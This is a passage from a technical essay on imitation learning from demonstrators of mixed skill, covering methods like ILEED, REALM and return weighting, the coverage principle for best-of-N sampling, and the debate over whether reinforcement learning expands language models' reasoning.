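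| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two least skilled | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two most skilled | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Least skilled and adequate | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Least and most skilled | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Adequate and most skilled | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

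The first three rows have the same number of demonstrators and the same amount of data, so the differences between them reflect the quality of the demonstrations. Policies trained on the most skilled pair's data scored 37 points higher than those trained on the least skilled pair's data with plain cloning, and 27 points higher with memory.

The effect of the number of people is much less clear. The single operator's data produced a better policy than 200 demonstrations from four people, but that operator was probably also better than the two adequate ones. No two rows differ in the number of people but match in skill and amount of data. The researchers think that both poor demonstrations and conflicting strategies lowered the results. Success on the mixed data fell when they replaced the mixture-density output with a single predicted action, with a relative drop of 58% on the hammer task,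 which supports the second cause. *Much Ado About Noising* later found that flow policies had no such advantage over predicting a single action on a several-operator version of that task, so the evidence for conflicting strategies is mixed.

Newer robot studies also suggest that inconsistent behaviour can hurt performance even when every demonstrator is competent. In *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback* (2026), Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu trained a simulated robot arm to get past an obstacle, using demonstrations that went either over or under it. Every demonstration succeeded, but a simple learner trained on both kinds tended to hit the obstacle. *Geometric Entropy* found that variety in the paths could help up to a point, and Shi and colleagues improved results by removing differences in speed. A developer therefore needs to know whether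 a pool's problem is low skill or conflicting habits, because a method that estimates skill may not help with conflicting habits.

### Estimating how far to trust each person

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called ILEED that learns a policy and the demonstrators' skill at the same time. It needs to know who recorded each action, but not how good anyone is. It assumes that there is one good policy π, and that each person follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random. If there are |A| possible actions, demonstrator i takes action a in state s with probability

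$$P(a \mid s, i) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

The *expertise* ρ lies between 0 (pure guessing) and 1 (always following π). It can vary with the state, since a person may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. To allow for this, the model gives each person a list of skills $\omega_i$ and each state a list f(s) of how much those skills matter there. It multiplies matching entries, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

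$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(\langle f(s), \omega_i\rangle\big).$$

Training then adjusts π, f and ω together to minimise the negative logarithm of P(a | s, i) over all the recorded actions. If every ρ is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

The loss works as an automatic weighting. Differentiating it shows that each recorded action pulls on the policy as it would under ordinary log loss, multiplied by

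$$r = \frac{\rho\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\rho)/|A|}.$$

By Bayes' rule, r is the probability that the action came from the good policy rather than a random choice. In a chess position with seven legal moves, a move to which the policy currently gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.97 if the player's expertise is 0.9, and 0.28 if it is 0.1. If the policy gives the move a probability of only 0.01, the weights are 0.39 and 0.008. An unusual move can therefore still change the policy if the player is trusted, but has almost no effect otherwise.

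When actions are continuous, demonstrators have no finite list to guess from, so ILEED uses a mixture density and widens its Gaussian components for less skilled demonstrators.

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. On the nut task, they compared it with the earlier results for cloning with memory:

| Operators | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
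|---|---|---|
| Two least skilled | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two adequate | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two most skilled | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Least skilled and adequate | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Least and most skilled | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Adequate and most skilled | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The gains were largest, at about 7 or 8 points, when both operators had similar skill. They fell to about 4 points in the mixed groups and disappeared in the full pool, where skill varied the most. This is odd for a method that works by distinguishing good demonstrators from bad ones, but each figure is an average of only three runs, so some of the pattern could be chance.

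A simulated test gave a similar result. Ten programs navigated around obstacles in a grid world, each following a trained policy some of the time and acting at random otherwise. When only one of the ten was competent, plain cloning scored 0.18 out of a possible 1 and ILEED scored 0.91. When all ten were equally competent, cloning still scored 0.63 and ILEED 0.94. At least part of ILEED's advantage must therefore come from something other than differences between demonstrators, perhaps from removing the random actions that even competent ones take.

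The clearest evidence for modelling skill comes from a test with three consecutive tasks. Each of three demonstrator programs was an expert at one task and nearly always acted at random in the other two. The best program averaged 0.44, while ILEED averaged 0.70. In the lawyer and cryptographer example, an imitator could beat both people because each wrote mostly about their own field, but here every program attempted every task, so ILEED had to work out which program was good at which task. However, when the programs acted well half of the time outside their speciality, the best program scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86.

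The researchers also applied ILEED to human chess endgames. They divided players into five groups by rating, without giving the model the groups' ranking. ILEED ordered all five groups correctly, with estimated expertise rising from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001.

### The same idea applied to language models

In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) adapted the formula to fine-tuning language models on labels from many annotators. The "action" is one of K possible answers to a question, and each annotator has a single expertise value. In one dataset, paid crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. To get a wide range of skill, the researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed most.

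With one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5 reached 92.4% accuracy using REALM and 84.7% using ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the correct labels gave 96.3%. The full comparison covered three datasets and two model sizes, with either one label or several per item. REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 combinations, by 2.9 points on average.

A fourth dataset served as a control. Trained raters of similar skill had labelled the emotions in its Reddit comments, so estimating skill could add little. REALM's results on this dataset were within 0.4 points of the best alternative. Because REALM's gains disappeared when the raters were similarly skilled, this is better evidence than ILEED's results that the gains come from differences in skill.

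The method currently works only with a fixed list of answers. A "random guess" has no obvious equivalent in free text, and a uniform choice among all possible tokens would poorly describe how an unskilled writer writes. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, and Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model may already resist some of the noise. The range of skill was deliberately wide, so an ordinary pool of annotators would probably show smaller gains.

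### When poor demonstrators are not random

Unskilled people rarely act at random. A learner driver, for example, brakes late fairly consistently. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the random guesses with a second, worse policy. It models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of good and poor behaviour, where expertise α is the share that is good. All demonstrators draw on the same two policies and differ only in α.

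This makes it possible to learn which actions are good by predicting who recorded them. Suppose that 90% of A's actions and 10% of B's are good, and both supply the same amount of data. A then recorded 90% of the good actions and 10% of the bad ones, so a classifier trained to guess who recorded each action also separates good actions from bad. The true values of α are unknown, so the method alternates between training the classifier with the current estimates and recalculating each person's α as the share of their actions that look good.

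The resulting scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. The imitator acts in the environment and learns to choose high-scoring actions, while the researchers keep retraining the scoring model on both the demonstrations and the imitator's behaviour.

They tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots with six artificial demonstrators, each of which mixed actions from a fully trained program with actions from an early version of it. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the scores were:

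| Method | Demonstrators 10–90% good | Demonstrators 5–15% good |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| WGAIL, an earlier weighting method with practice | 1,744 | 972 |
| *Imitating the Imperfect* | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| GAIL, given only the good actions | 5,660 | 5,542 |

The new method did about as well as one that was given information about which actions were good. The comparison with ILEED is uneven because ILEED learns only from recordings, while the new method can also practise. However, WGAIL could also practise, and it did far worse than the new method.

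Two features of the test make the result hard to extend to human demonstrators. The artificial demonstrators all made the same kind of mistakes, which fit the method's assumptions exactly. The method also keeps a set of actions that it treats as good, and the researchers matched the size of that set to the true share of good actions. In the 5–15% test, doubling the set from a tenth of the data to a fifth reduced the Ant score from 5,932 to 1,757. Halving it instead made almost no difference, so a small set is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know the true share.

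### Keeping only the good recordings

If the recordings come with returns, a developer can use those instead of inferring skill. Hong and colleagues sample trajectory i with a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\alpha}},$$

where $G_i$ is the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α now controls how selective the weighting is. Suppose experts who always score 1 supply 10% of the trajectories and novices who always score 0 supply the rest. At α = 1, the experts' share of the sampled data rises to 23%. At α = 0.2 it is 94%, and at α = 0.1 it is over 99.9%. By the average-return result, an ideal clone's score rises to match.

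How much this weighting can help depends on the pool. Hong and colleagues measure this potential with the *positive-sided variance*, the variance of returns counting only those above the average. If a share p of the pool are experts who score 1 and the rest are novices who score 0, it equals p(1 − p)². This is zero when everyone is an expert or a novice, and largest when a third are experts. They tested the weighting on 62 datasets, using plain cloning and three offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, which use recorded rewards to look for better actions than those in the data. It helped considerably where a few good trajectories were mixed with many poor ones, and did at least as well as uniform sampling on more ordinary datasets.

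Deleting failed demonstrations may be preferable to a more sophisticated method. In one robomimic test, an operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that threw it outside. Trained on all 200 attempts, cloning with memory succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm that also used the rewards. Deleting the failures would probably have worked better than either, since cloning with memory reached 99.3% on this task with 100 successful demonstrations from the two most skilled operators.

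Removing weaker but successful demonstrations is harder to justify. On the nut task, one pool combined demonstrations from the most skilled and least skilled pairs of demonstrators. Dropping the least skilled pair would raise the success rate of plain cloning from 46.7% to 58.7%, but lower that of cloning with memory from 73.3% to 66.0%. Filtering out imperfect data hurts a learner that can use it. Return also can't identify the weaker demonstrations in this pool, because they all succeeded, so a developer would need some other score, such as the time taken.

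Pan, Lu and colleagues describe one earlier method that learns to recognise good demonstrations from people's quality ratings of a small part of the data, and another that asks people which of two demonstrations is better.

The imitator's own attempts are another source of information. In Bateman and colleagues' obstacle task, a person watches the robot and picks out failed attempts. The system learns a probability distribution around each failed path, subtracts it from a uniform distribution, and multiplies the policy by the result. The product is small near the failed path, so the policy avoids that region from then on without relearning the rest of the task. They report a 90% improvement in success rate in simulation and 50% on a real robot. However, success dropped sharply when the system applied this correction to the whole path, because the start and end of a failed attempt are often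 fine. They therefore exempted every region that at least half of the demonstrations passed through.

### Lucky recordings

A high return does not always indicate skill. Suppose half the demonstrators take a safe route that always earns 0.6, while the other half take a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The safe route earns twice as much on average. Plain cloning copies both equally and earns 0.45 on average.

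Weighting the trajectories by return with α = 0.2 gives the successful gambles, which make up only 15% of the data, so much weight that the clone gambles 69% of the time and earns 0.39. The weighted recordings have an average return of 0.87, which doesn't reveal the clone's low return, because weighting selects the gamblers who won but can't make the imitator win as often as they did.

Hong and colleagues recognise this problem and prove their guarantee only for environments in which the same actions always lead to the same result. They relax this condition for one kind of luck, an easy starting position, by replacing the return with the *advantage*, which is the return minus the average return of trajectories from that starting state. A driver who begins close to the destination then gets no credit for arriving early. This correction doesn't help with the gamble, where everyone starts in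 the same place and the luck comes later. In practice, they found that weighting could still improve results in random environments, so the problem isn't always as severe as in this example.

Labelling each episode with its demonstrator's name would help here too. If each person recorded 50 attempts, a habitual gambler's average return would typically be within about 0.06 of 0.3, clearly below 0.6. Weighting people by their average return is therefore safer than weighting single episodes by their outcomes, but it gives a good demonstrator's occasional bad recording the same weight as their other recordings.

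### Asking for a skilled demonstrator

Labelling keeps all the data and gives the model a label c describing each recording, such as a chess rating. The model learns P(a | h, c), the probability of an action a given the history h and the label. At run time, the user chooses c. If the labels identify the demonstrators, an ideal imitator given the best demonstrator's label achieves that person's return, which removes the gap between the average and the best. The weaker demonstrators' recordings can still help the network learn what a chess position or a camera image contains.

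Chess is well suited to this because nearly every player has a rating, and each rating summarises many games, so one lucky win has little effect on it. The Maia bots learn from players within a particular range of ratings, which amounts to choosing the label before training. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* instead supplies the ratings as labels, so one model can imitate players of different strengths.

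A model may still play above or below its labelled level, because its strength also depends on how it chooses among the predicted moves. The first Maia bot, for instance, plays well above the players it learned from. A developer who wants a realistic training partner would have to check the model's actual strength.

Another common label is the return of the episode. During training, the model receives the return that each trajectory eventually earned, and at run time the user asks for a high one. This has the same weakness as weighting by return, in a more extreme form. In the gambling example, every trajectory that earned 1 was a gamble, so a model asked for 1 always gambles and earns 0.3 on average. If the user asks for 0.6 instead, the model always takes the safe route and earns 0.6, twice as much. Hong and colleagues note that several leading offline methods, including some that condition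 on return, rely on the same assumption that the environment is deterministic.

Using the advantage as the label removes differences between starting positions, as it does for weights. A better label for the gamble would be the average return that follows each choice, which is 0.3 for gambling and 0.6 for the safe route. But the developer then has to estimate how good actions are, which is the problem offline reinforcement learning addresses. On the robomimic nut task, BCQ scored only 50.0% with one operator's data and 14.0% with six operators' data, well below plain cloning in both cases, so the developer can't assume these estimates are accurate.

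A user may also request a rating outside the range of the data. Suppose players rated 1000 blunder on 10% of moves, players rated 2000 blunder on 2%, and a user asks for 3000. If the log odds of a blunder keep falling at the same rate, the model will blunder on about 0.4% of moves. If the network's response levels off, the rate will stay at 2%, and it could even rise. All three outcomes fit the training data equally well. Playing at 3000 also requires finding moves that the recorded players would have missed, and the number 3000 contains no information about those moves.

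A model can be asked for a label that appears in its training data, but never with the current state. For example, in a delivery task, short routes might always earn 1 and long routes never more than 0.5. If the model is asked for 1 on a long route, the training loss doesn't constrain what it does, because that combination never occurred in the data.

### When agreement is mistaken for skill

ILEED and REALM have no outside measure of quality, so they infer each demonstrator's skill from how well their choices fit a common policy. This works if there are few right choices and many wrong ones, but it can fail badly if demonstrators make the same mistake.

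Suppose ten chess players face positions with seven legal moves each. Three always find the best move, and the other seven always choose the same tempting mistake. ILEED's formula offers two simple explanations:

| Explanation | Expertise of the three strong players | Expertise of the seven weak players | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best move is good | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × ln 7 ≈ 1.36 |
| The mistake is good | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × ln 7 ≈ 0.58 |

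Training favours the second explanation, in which the mistake is expert play and the three strong players are guessing. More games would only reinforce this. If the seven weak players chose at random instead, they would share no mistake, and the method would find the best move. The method therefore has the same weakness as voting at low temperature.

Knowing who made each move can help if people share the mistake only occasionally. Suppose the tempting mistake exists in one position out of ten, the weak players otherwise choose at random, and the model gives each player a single expertise value for all positions. The correct explanation still has an average loss of 1.36, but learning the mistake in that one position now raises the average loss to about 1.50, because the model would have to lower its estimate of the strong players' expertise everywhere else. The model can therefore use the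 other positions to estimate who is skilled, and so which move is right in the disputed one. Without names, it could not link moves in one position to moves in another.

Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each annotator's typical errors by comparing everyone's labels, can fail in this way. It was a strong competitor to REALM on the real crowd data, but Ghiasvand and colleagues then tested it with one accurate simulated annotator and two who were right only 10% of the time. On a set of four-option science questions, a model trained on its combined labels got 19.4% right, compared with 44.9% for a model trained on all the raw labels and 56.6% for REALM. They attribute this to the unreliable majority pulling the method's estimates towards a false consensus.

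REALM itself succeeded in a similar test on everyday physics questions with two options. The same two poor annotators gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, and so agreed with each other on most questions. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76% with REALM. This result needs an explanation, because REALM's loss should favour the majority. Treating the accurate annotator as reliable and the others as guessers gives a minimum average loss of about 0.57, whereas treating the two inaccurate ones as reliable would lower it to about 0.45.

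The most plausible explanation is that the pre-trained model could already answer many of the questions correctly. Its answers would then match the accurate annotator's early in training, and that annotator would gain weight before the model learned the majority's errors. Two results fit this account. The smallest model, which did little better than chance even when trained on correct labels, gained only one point from REALM. The medium-sized model's accuracy rose from about 42% to 66% when the expertise values adjusted five times faster. An imitator trained from scratch would not start with this ability.

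Pan, Lu and colleagues' method sorts actions into two groups, but the data don't show which group is the good one. Swapping the groups and replacing every α with 1 − α would fit the data equally well. They therefore ask an expert to check five actions, and reverse all the scores if most of the five are scored wrongly. Checking one action worked about as well, because the two groups were almost perfectly separated in the main test. With human data, the groups would overlap more, so a single check would be much less reliable.

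Deliberate variety can also look the same as low skill. If a driver can pass a lorry only on the left or the right, a skilled driver who chooses the left 70% of the time produces the same frequencies as one who always intends to go left but has an expertise of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true policy if it is given the skills that matter in each state and the states overlap enough in the skills they need. Lowering the estimate of a person's expertise in one state would then also lower it in others, where the data might contradict it. With more demonstrators, a false explanation is less likely to fit everywhere. In practice, however, the method has to learn which skills matter from the same data.

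ILEED can misjudge skilled demonstrators who have different habits, even when each demonstration is labelled with who gave it. Suppose driver A always passes on the left and supplies 70% of the recordings, while driver B always passes on the right. With three possible actions, ILEED's loss is lowest when A has an expertise of 1 and B has an expertise of 0. The average loss is then 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a policy that keeps both routes. The resulting imitator drives safely, because passing on the left is a good choice, but the model has wrongly rated B, a competent driver, as having no expertise.

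The same error would do more damage where people want different things. Ghiasvand and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a reference answer, and distinguish it from work that tries to preserve disagreement between annotators. Letters about the ring road have no reference answer. If most of the letters supported the road, a model of this kind would rate the road's opponents as unskilled writers only because their opinion was unpopular.

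## What later training can draw from a mixed imitator

A developer who can check answers automatically can train the imitator on the whole pool of demonstrators and let a later stage pick out what works, without first working out which demonstrators are good. A pool with a poor average may then be a better starting point than one demonstrator with a good average.

### Twenty people and a checker

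Suppose twenty people supply equal amounts of data, and each test problem has one person who always solves it and nineteen who never do. An ideal clone of this pool is right 5% of the time. If it writes N independent solutions and a reliable checker picks out any correct one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^N.

Compare this with a clone of one person who always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest:

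| Attempts per problem | Clone of the pool | Clone of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% |

More attempts don't help the clone of one person, because its success rate on the remaining problems is zero.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Both depend on the checker, since only about three of the 60 answers from the pool's clone would be right.

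### What coverage measures

*Coverage* describes how much probability a model leaves on good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. Let π be a distribution of responses, such as the pool's, and π̂ the trained model. Draw a prompt x from a distribution μ and then a whole response y from π, and let $u(x,y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ be the number of times likelier that response is under π than under the model. Their *coverage profile* is

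$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\big[\,u(x,y) \ge N\,\big].$$

Cov_N is the chance that a response drawn from the pool is at least N times less likely under the model than in the pool, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose the only person who can solve a problem always writes the same solution, and the model gives it a probability of 0.05% instead of the pool's 5%. The ratio is 100, so Cov_N on that problem is 5% for every N up to 100 and zero beyond that. Finding the solution with 95% probability would take about 6,000 samples instead of 60.

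Chen and colleagues prove that coverage controls how well best-of-N can work. Let π_T be any policy we want to match, such as the solver's. If Cov_M(π_T ‖ π̂) is at most ½ and N is at least 2M log(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-N falls short of π_T's by at most Cov_M(π_T ‖ π̂) + ε. A perfect clone of the twenty people gives the solution one twentieth of the solver's probability, so the coverage term is zero for any M above 20. The theorem then guarantees 95% success with about 120 samples, twice as many as necessary. They also prove that for any model and any π_T, there is some reward on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N(π_T ‖ π̂).

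A model can cover a pool of demonstrators well but cover one member much less well. If it misses 1% of the pool's responses, that 1% could all come from the solver, who wrote only 5% of the data. The model would then miss a fifth of what the solver writes. In general, for a demonstrator i who contributes a share w_i of the data, both the failure probability and the number of samples needed can be 1/w_i times those for the pool, so coverage is least assured for people who contribute little.

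### Why coverage can improve faster than log loss

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* assumes realizability and N ≥ 8. Write π_D for the pool's distribution, and let π̂ be the model in Π with the lowest log loss on n recorded responses. Let m(α) be the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in Π so closely that no response's log probability is off by more than α. With probability at least 1 − δ,

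$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{n}\Big) + \frac{m(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where c is a constant.

The part in large brackets measures the size of the model class at a fine resolution, and it is divided by log N, so it shrinks when the user can draw more samples. The remaining part is not divided by log N, but it measures the class very coarsely, treating models as the same unless their log probabilities differ by more than c log N. The horizon H does not appear in the formula, although it can still affect the bound through the size of the class. The Hellinger bounds for one demonstrator also imply good coverage, but that guarantee doesn't improve as N grows.

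The same model can score much worse on log loss than on coverage. Excess log loss is the average of log(π_D/π̂), whereas coverage only measures how often this quantity reaches log N. If the pool gives a certain response once in 1,000 times, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a dataset of 500 recordings. A model free to give the response any probability would then give it zero, which makes the expected log loss infinite, but the coverage failure is only 0.1%.

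Long responses cause a similar gap. Chen and colleagues construct a class of single-parameter models in which, for any learner that picks a model from the class, the excess log loss can be at least H/(4n) with probability at least ¼. For n = 1,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, this is 0.5. Their general conversion from log loss to coverage would require about 22,000 samples or more to reduce the failure probability to 5%. The theorem gives a much better guarantee because it is not derived from log loss.

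The proof relies on the heavy penalty that log loss gives a model for nearly ruling out a response that was recorded. Whenever a model makes a recorded response N times less likely than the pool does, it loses log N in log likelihood compared with the true distribution. Training would not select a model with many such failures, because it would fit the recordings worse than the true distribution, which is also in Π. A larger N increases the penalty for each failure, which explains the factor 1/log N.

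The theorem describes the exact minimiser of log loss, which practical training only approximates. For simple models that apply a linear function to fixed features, the researchers show that models trained with ordinary gradient descent can have worse coverage when responses are longer, and that normalising the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

### How a lower loss can lose a minority

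Chen and colleagues also trained small transformers to write paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers. Each graph had four valid paths, and the demonstrating program picked one by a rule about odd and even node numbers, which it reversed in 10% of the graphs. The prompt revealed which version of the rule applied, but only through a calculation that the model couldn't learn in the available training. For the model, the data therefore resembled an unlabelled pool from two demonstrators, one supplying 90% of the paths and the other 10%.

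The model had already trained on equal amounts of both kinds of graph, along with a third kind. During fine-tuning on the 90/10 mixture, its excess log loss kept falling, but its coverage improved at first and then worsened in the second half of training, as the model lost the minority's rule. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than log loss did.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can't determine which rule applies, so it picks one at random and follows it to the end of the path.

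| How often the model follows the majority rule | Log loss | Success with 1 sample | Success with 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 94% |

The 90% policy predicts the data better and is more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the 50% policy is the better starting point for someone with a checker and five attempts.

Developers can't measure coverage directly on human data, because nobody knows the true probability of each response. The researchers therefore propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. The developer compares each version with every rival, counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability, and keeps the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, versions chosen this way did better on pass@N than those chosen for the lowest log loss.

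In a further experiment with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, excess log loss grew in proportion to path length, while coverage did not depend on it. The researchers designed the artificial graphs in both experiments to show these effects, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large the effects are in a language model trained on human text.

### From sampling to reinforcement learning

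Best-of-N has to search every time someone uses the model, while reinforcement learning does the search during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

A common version called GRPO gives answer i the score

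$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers to that problem. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the group provides no signal.

Coverage therefore matters here too. A clone that solves a problem 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 34% of its groups of eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.08% of groups contain a success, and a clone that never solves the problem gets no signal from it. However, Chen and colleagues' proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N, and they note that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown.

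### Whether rewards create new solutions

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training only makes existing solutions more frequent or also produces solutions that the original imitator, the *base model*, would almost never sample. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) has the subtitle "How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models", while *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

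Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models, and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. In one experiment they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 1 attempt and within 256.

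| Training steps | Training problems, 1 / 256 attempts | New olympiad problems, 1 / 256 attempts | MATH500 problems, 1 / 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Success on the first attempt rose more than fourfold on the training problems, but the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than before. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, a reinforcement-trained model solved 19, all among the 23 its base model solved.

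Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base models' results. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was similar for programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

But their conclusion that base models consistently overtake the trained ones is too strong. On MATH500, the models trained with the six reinforcement-learning algorithms they compared scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. In a published sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not. One percentage point on MATH500 is only five problems, so these differences are too small to establish a new ability, but they don't support a general decline either.

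Later evidence partly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly at temperature 0 before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But its single-sample success rate on them was already 23.5%, so the result is little evidence about solutions that are extremely rare. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but also finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning.

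*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The result doesn't show that rewards alone can expand the limit, because the guidance brings in outside solutions, in effect adding a better demonstrator to the pool. Yue and colleagues also found that adding such a demonstrator, by training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised its success rate at every number of attempts they tried.

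Both sides could be right, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it already knew can produce long solutions that are practically new. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time.

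Comparisons at 256 or 1,024 attempts can't settle whether this happens often. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so the dispute is only meaningful for a realistic number. They also tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger training runs would let trained models overtake their base models. There is fairly good evidence that short training on small models mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but this evidence is a poor guide to the largest current systems.

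### Losing variety in fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can reduce coverage through a shift like the one from 50% to 90% in the graph example. Training reinforces an approach that solves many problems, and the model then uses it even on problems that only a rarer approach would solve.

Adding randomness after training doesn't fully repair this. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped somewhat. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model lowered the success rate at 128 attempts.

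Robot policies can lose variety even faster. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, researchers pre-trained flow policies on demonstrations, deleted the demonstrations, and let simulated robots practise with rewards. One method applies best-of-N to individual actions: the flow policy generates several, and a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, selects one. During practice, the researchers either kept training the flow policy by cloning, now on the robot's own recent actions, or froze it and kept training the critic.

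After a million practice steps, the frozen policies succeeded in 85% of trials on a task with cubes and 71% on a task with a ball, compared with 40% and 19% for policies that continued cloning. The policies that continued cloning quickly forgot the original demonstrations and proposed a narrower range of actions. The critic then received little varied experience and became worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. Removing the cloning loss prevented this collapse, but making it ten times stronger or weaker did not, so the main cause was the robot's imitation of its own narrow behaviour rather than the reward.

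The same collapse occurred with the six-operator robomimic demonstrations of lifting a cube and putting a can in a bin. Freezing the policy worked about as well there as keeping the demonstrations. Freezing also allowed improvement after pre-training on deliberately poor data, because the critic could learn to pick the better actions from a varied set.

When the researchers replaced the flow policy with a single bell curve, freezing no longer helped. *Much Ado About Noising*, however, found that flow policies seldom beat regression when a robot only clones its demonstrators. Variety that makes little difference to a clone's own success may therefore still help a later training stage that can choose among the actions the clone proposes. A frozen policy can't propose actions far outside what it has learned, and the researchers expect that it would need to adapt if the environment changed greatly.

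Another way to preserve variety is to train a small network to choose the starting noise. In the lorry example, always choosing a positive z would send the car to the right without removing the left-hand route from the flow policy. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, DSRL, that does this with cloned diffusion policies. The paper's own version raised the average return on all six simulated tasks tested, for example from 197 to 223 on a humanoid robot. However, its policies learned from rewards from the start, so those results don't measure how well the method preserves human demonstrators' habits.

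### What reward-trained models can't show about imitation

Today's leading language models are imitators that developers have trained further with rewards. Yue and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning as the key driver of the gains that OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-1.5 made in mathematics and programming. When such a model outperforms the people whose text it learned from, that alone doesn't show what imitating many people can achieve.

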